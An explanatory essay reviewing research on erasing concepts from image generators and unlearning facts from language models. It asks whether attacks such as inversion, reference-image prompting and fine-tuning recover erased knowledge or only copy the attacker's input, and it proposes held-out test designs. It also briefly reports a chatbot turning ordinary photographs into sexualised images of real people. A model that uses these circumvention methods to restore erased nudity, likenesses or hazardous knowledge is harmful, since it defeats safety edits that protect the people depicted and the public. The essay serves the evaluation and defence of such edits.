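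Objects would make a cleaner test because their details are harder to assemble from general knowledge. But when Komaei Koma and colleagues tested ten objects with ordinary sampling, a classifier found the erased object in only 0.0% to 1.2% of images from four concept-erased models. Ordinary sampling seems to reveal much less about those edits than learned embeddings do.

### One reference picture and a prompt

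*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, by contrast, presents an attack called Recall, which gives the erased model a text prompt and an image derived from a reference picture of the concept. The reference pictures came from other generators that could still produce the concept. The paper also reports a baseline in which models edited with ten different methods received only the reference picture.

| Erased concept | Reference-only success, average | Range over ten erased models |
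| --- | --- | --- |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 0% |
| Church | 15.2% | 4–20% |
| Parachute | 83.2% | 20–96% |

Each row depends on one reference picture, so the differences between concepts may be differences between three pictures. With one picture, an input-only score can only be 0% or 100%. If the style classifier didn't recognise the Van Gogh reference, we would expect 0% even from a model that copied it perfectly. The model may also have lost the brushwork while redrawing the picture.

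For parachutes, nine of the ten models scored between 84% and 96% despite having very different edits, while ESD scored only 20%. The nine high scores look like copying, or at least like something the edits don't affect. A high success rate for parachutes with both picture and text would therefore reveal little about what the text recovered. The low baseline for churches leaves more room for retained knowledge, but it isn't a full control. The word "church" might help any capable model interpret a blurred tower, so a full control would require giving the same picture and prompt to a model never trained on churches.

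The study argues that Recall recovers the concept's original distribution instead of transforming the reference picture, citing the variety of its successful outputs. The measures of variety included LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look, and a distance between features from the image model DINO. For churches erased with ESD, LPIPS ranged from 0.38 to 0.44 across four reference pictures, and the DINO distance ranged from 0.84 to 0.89. The outputs varied more than with the reference alone and about as much as with text alone.

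These results make exact copying unlikely. But the church test used 50 different prompts, which would vary the surroundings even if the building stayed the same. The reference-only images had no text to vary them. A better test would keep the prompt and reference fixed, change only the noise, and measure differences within the building.

### Testing on churches the attacker never showed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker real evidence and still tested for information that the evidence did not supply. They randomly split facts that a language model was supposed to have forgotten into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$. The attacker fine-tunes the model on $T$, and the experimenter then asks it about the facts in $V$.

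The facts must be independent, such as the years of unrelated events, so that learning some of them doesn't reveal the others. The unlearning method acted on both $T$ and $V$. If it only hid the facts, undoing the hiding for $T$ may also undo it for $V$, without anyone teaching the model the answers in $V$ again.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In each run, the attacker trained the unlearned model on 628 facts, and the 157 facts kept back formed the test set $V$. Their *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after this training, divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same training. For facts learned in the original training, every unlearning method that preserved the model's other abilities had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

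The ratio does not correct for guessing. If the questions had four choices and the original model scored 60%, random guessing would give a recovery rate of 42%. An 88% recovery rate would correspond to an accuracy of 52.8%, or 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing. That would still be strong evidence that most of the information had survived.

Deeb and Roger also require that training on $T$ not improve accuracy on $V$ in a model that never learned either set. This is the same as the never-trained control, but it is easier to satisfy because the experimenter can choose facts that don't help to predict one another.

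For images, we could test this with famous churches. Suppose a model could draw 50 of them by name before an erasure method removed churches. The attacker fine-tunes the erased model on pictures of 40, labeled with their names. The experimenter then asks for the other 10 by name and uses a landmark classifier to check which buildings appear. The attacker's pictures can teach the model about steeples and pointed windows, but they don't show the façade of a held-out church such as the Sagrada Família.

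This would fix the main problem with Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth attack, which tested for the same objects it had taught. A never-trained model should go through the same fine-tuning and test. It should use the same text encoder, because the encoder may associate "Sagrada Família" with Barcelona or with its architect and so help the model guess. The experimenter should also remove any training picture that shows one of the 10 test churches in the background.

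The same design would work for people. An experimenter could erase 50 celebrities, give the attacker photographs of 40, and compare the outputs for the other 10 names with real photographs of those people. On *MYSTIQUE*'s scale, the right person would score about 0.7 and an unrelated one about 0.01. A name can suggest someone's sex or ethnicity, so the comparison should include other people who share those traits.

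The design is less suitable for an invented object taught by brief fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned through brief fine-tuning can appear more thoroughly removed than facts learned in the original training. An erasure method might therefore do well on an invented object and much worse on churches.

Failure to recover the 10 test churches wouldn't prove that the model had forgotten them. If the erasure method edited each name separately, fine-tuning on 40 names might restore only those 40. The experimenter could check for this by running the same attack on a copy of the model known to retain the knowledge, such as one with the 50 names blocked in the text encoder and the image generator untouched. If the attack can't recover the 10 test churches from that copy, it isn't sensitive enough to show that they are gone.

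## Does the distinction matter if the forbidden image appears either way?

The distinction matters when a developer claims that an edit removed churches from a model's weights, because a church that came from the attacker's own input doesn't refute that claim. It doesn't matter when a company runs an image service that must never produce a certain picture, since that picture is a failure wherever it came from. Both standards are reasonable, but only the first requires evidence of where the image came from.

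### Removing knowledge and suppressing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace the two aims to the history of unlearning. Researchers first wanted to remove a person's data from a trained model, partly because of the European Union's "right to be forgotten". With generative models, they began to use "unlearning" also for stopping a model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other, because blocking a word can leave the knowledge in place, and a model can still draw something after its developer has removed the obvious pictures of it from the training data.

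Their example of the latter is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data has no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's own photographs that show him. The model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse when given his name, so it learned what he looks like. Its developers had removed a class of pictures, which is much narrower than removing the concept.

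The best reason to judge erasure by the model's weights, rather than by whether the forbidden image appears, is that no erasure method could pass the second test. Accurate inversion makes even a model that was never trained return almost any picture.

A fake explicit image harms the person it shows whether or not the model was trained on images of them. Developers erase nudity and likenesses mostly to keep such images from appearing. Bogen and colleagues think that people in many legal and policy disputes also care mainly about suppressing outputs.

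### Knowledge that comes back in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal can't control what a capable language model does. They assume that unlearning works so well that the model behaves as if it had never seen the forbidden material. But language models can learn from their prompts, so a user can explain the missing concept in the prompt, and the model can reason with it as though it had never been removed.

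Their example is a model that must not retain the concept of a tiger. The model represents a cat as having ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as big, striped and galloping. The developer removes "tiger" but has to keep "big" and "striped", because removing them would damage the model's concept of a zebra. A user can then put the tiger back by describing a big, striped cat.

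They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to be imperfect because the meaning of a query depends on its context. Their argument applies only to unlearning used to control content, which excludes unlearning for privacy.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiment, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues later ran a closely related one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology, then asked them 1,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Additional training that scrambles a model's internal processing of such text made them resist answering even with the passage. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the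 passage.

The argument is in one way stronger for images. A language model must understand a passage to use it, but a diffusion model can return a picture without understanding anything, as the dog-face model did with churches. The tiger example also has a direct counterpart in images, since a developer who removes churches will want to keep towers, stone walls and pointed windows for castles and town halls.

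The argument of Shumailov and colleagues is weaker when the attacker wants something new. Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't reason about its prompt, and a verbal description can't make it reproduce a stranger's face. A learned embedding of Van Gogh's style didn't work on the photograph-only model, which suggests that a small amount of supplied evidence isn't enough when the weights lack the style. Systems built to accept reference pictures, however, are trained to carry a face or a style into new images. The closer a generator is to having that ability, the better the argument applies to it.

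### What does the attacker gain?

O'Brien and colleagues note that if an attacker can look up the dangerous information in a supplied passage, the model probably adds little, because the attacker could have read it without the model. We can likewise ask what an attacker gains from a generated image that they couldn't easily have got some other way.

An attacker who inverts an explicit image and regenerates it ends up with a slightly worse copy of a file they already had. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report new figures for this case in *VisualErase*. They reran TINA+, their own inversion attack, and used a vision-language model to judge whether the outputs showed recognisable nudity, because the usual detector often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. The attack succeeded on 42.4% of inputs with the original model and on 39.0% to 47.5% with eight erased models.

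One of the two highest scores came from SalUn, a method that completely blocked all six prompt and embedding attacks but badly damaged the model's ordinary images. Such a drastic edit is unlikely to have left more knowledge of nudity than the original model had, so copying explains the pattern better. The attack therefore provides no clear evidence of residual knowledge, and the attacker has gained nothing.

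This changes if the supplied image is incomplete. If someone uploads a picture of a clothed person and the model removes the clothes, the harm is in the part the model adds.

That has already happened on a large scale. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users discovered in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs posted online into sexualised images of the people in them. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued Elon Musk's AI company for allowing this (Huo, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon sue Elon Musk's SpaceXSI over deepfake nonconsensual sexual images*).

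The attacker can turn one portrait into any number of scenes that never took place. The portrait supplies the person's face, so the model needs no residual knowledge of her, only general knowledge of bodies, clothes and lighting. The model probably never learned most private individuals by name, so there is nothing about them to erase. Erasing nudity might therefore help even though erasing the person wouldn't, and a test has to specify which of the two concepts it is about.

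Similarly, someone who teaches a generator a painter's style from a few paintings, as happened with the photograph-only model, can keep producing new pictures in that style indefinitely, which could take commissions away from a living artist. Bogen and colleagues explain that US copyright protects particular works and not the ideas in them, so an imitation might do this damage without infringing copyright.

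Residual knowledge still affects how much work an attack takes. If the erased model retains the style, an attacker may need only a learned embedding. Otherwise they need to train an adapter, which may not be much of an obstacle for a determined attacker.

### Can an edit learn to refuse a picture?

Most erasure methods train on words, so it isn't surprising that pictures get past them. Several recent methods also use pictures, but they don't all defend against the same thing.

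*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Co-Erasing, a method in which the original model generates images of the unwanted concept and an image encoder processes them during training. These images help specify what the edit should remove. For a church, they direct it towards the cross and Gothic windows and away from nearby trees. The developers then discard the image branch, so the finished model has not been specifically trained to resist an uploaded image.

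TICoE, which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Text Prompts*, comes closer by giving the denoising network noised latents of reference pictures. They warn that learning from images can also suppress things that merely look like the erased concept, so they check, for example, whether a model with guns erased can still draw cameras. But their training target pairs each noised picture with a description of the concept, and an attacker can leave the description out.

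VisualErase trains without words too. For each picture of the concept, Xiang and colleagues make a matching picture without it. They turn a Van Gogh into a realistic scene with the same layout, give Taylor Swift a different face, or add clothes. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of its counterpart. They add noise $\epsilon$ to the original and train the network to predict whatever noise would lead from there to the counterpart:

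$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t=\frac{z^{\text{src}}_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\left(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Substituting the mixing formula for $z^{\text{src}}_t$ gives the second form, which is the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. The network learns to remove the brushwork as if it were more noise.

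They apply this target both with the picture's prompt and with null text. Another loss keeps the network's predictions on the counterparts close to the original model's. The table shows what each part contributed when they erased Van Gogh's style. The last column gives the distance between generated and real photographs, so lower is better.

| Version | TINA+ success | Distance from real photographs |
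| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 76% | 14.0 |
| Trained with prompts only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Trained with null text only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Trained with both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus the loss on counterparts | 0% | 14.7 |

Training the network on images did little to stop TINA+ until the training also included those images without text. If the same is true of TICoE, it may also be vulnerable to TINA+. The choice of which weights to edit matters too. When Xiang and colleagues applied their full method to only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which are the ones UCE edits, TINA+ still succeeded 46% of the time.

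The complete method also reduced TINA+'s success rate to 6% for Taylor Swift, compared with 94% against STEREO, and to 0% for nudity. It was clearly better at stopping outputs than every other method tested.

A score of 0% is harder to interpret as evidence that the knowledge has gone. A model trained without any Van Goghs would probably copy one at least some of the time, so 0% may be well below what real ignorance would produce. The edited model has learned a specific response to this brushwork, so its weights must contain information that distinguishes the brushwork from other textures. Xiang and colleagues describe the result as erasing the ability to generate the concept, but it could also be a very good built-in filter.

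One check would be to give the edited model a Monet. If it reproduces the Monet accurately and turns only the Van Gogh into a realistic scene, it is recognising Van Gogh. The quality scores in the table can't show this because they come from ordinary prompts.

Copying is still possible after the edit. TINA+ adds fresh noise to its target, and the edited network moves the result toward the counterpart as it removes that noise. EDICT, the exactly reversible sampler, adds no noise, so it would presumably still return the painting.

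### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose | What the developer needs to show | Does returning a supplied picture count as a failure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing copyrighted or personal data | The model knows no more than one trained without the data | No |
| Releasing open weights | Restoring the concept is no easier than teaching it to a never-trained model, and that is hard enough to matter | No, unless the attacker gains something new |
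| Running a service that accepts uploads | Users can't get forbidden images from the whole system | Yes, if the service forbids that picture |

For data removal, the right comparison is with a model never trained on the data, but it may not satisfy a court. Bogen and colleagues argue that if a company retrains its model without an artist's work and still gets a similar picture, this doesn't show that the work wasn't the cause, because other copies of it may remain in the data. If the retrained model draws something different, that doesn't prove much for the artist either, since two models trained on the same data can give different outputs.

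Privacy law can also require different remedies. A person who never consented to the use of her photographs may want them removed from the training data, regardless of what the model can still generate. But in 2019 the EU's highest court accepted that Google could remove certain results from the European versions of its search engine without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

When the purpose is removal, we may even want a model that works well with supplied evidence. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, point out that someone who has had her records removed from a language model may later paste them into a prompt and expect help. They tested six unlearning methods, and all six made models worse at using removed facts supplied in the prompt. On one model, performance on this task fell by 15.5% to 100%. Adding a term to the training objective that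 rewards correct use of supplied facts raised the average score on that model from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, while recall without the facts changed by only about two percentage points. The image equivalent would be a model that can't draw a woman from her name but will still adjust the lighting in her own photograph, which is nearly the opposite of what VisualErase aims for.

With open weights, the attacker can fine-tune the model, attach an adapter and delete any filter, so even a model that relearns the concept no faster than one never trained on it may offer little protection. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Redmiles and Troncoso (2025) studied removing images of children from training data. They conclude that current filtering gives limited protection for closed-weight models and none for open-weight ones, and that fine-tuning can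 reintroduce a concept even after perfect filtering.

The filtered language models did much better, resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. This may be because hazardous biology consists of many separate facts, while a few dozen pictures can show most of the features of a style or a face.

A hosted service needs testing as a whole, with its filters on and with inputs that users can send. Those are normally photographs, masks and prompts, not seed latents computed from the weights. But a service may invert an uploaded photograph itself. Image editors commonly do this, which is partly why Weng and colleagues test inverted latents. Counting the forbidden images that come out doesn't require a comparison with a model that was never trained on the concept.

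The company needs this distinction to decide what to fix. If a model never trained on the concept produces the same forbidden image from the same upload, further erasure won't help unless it goes beyond removing knowledge, as VisualErase does. Otherwise the company has to check uploads or outputs. A filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, as Bogen and colleagues note, so the complete system still contains information about him even if the generator has none. That is acceptable on the company's own servers, but it would not satisfy someone who had asked for the information to be removed.
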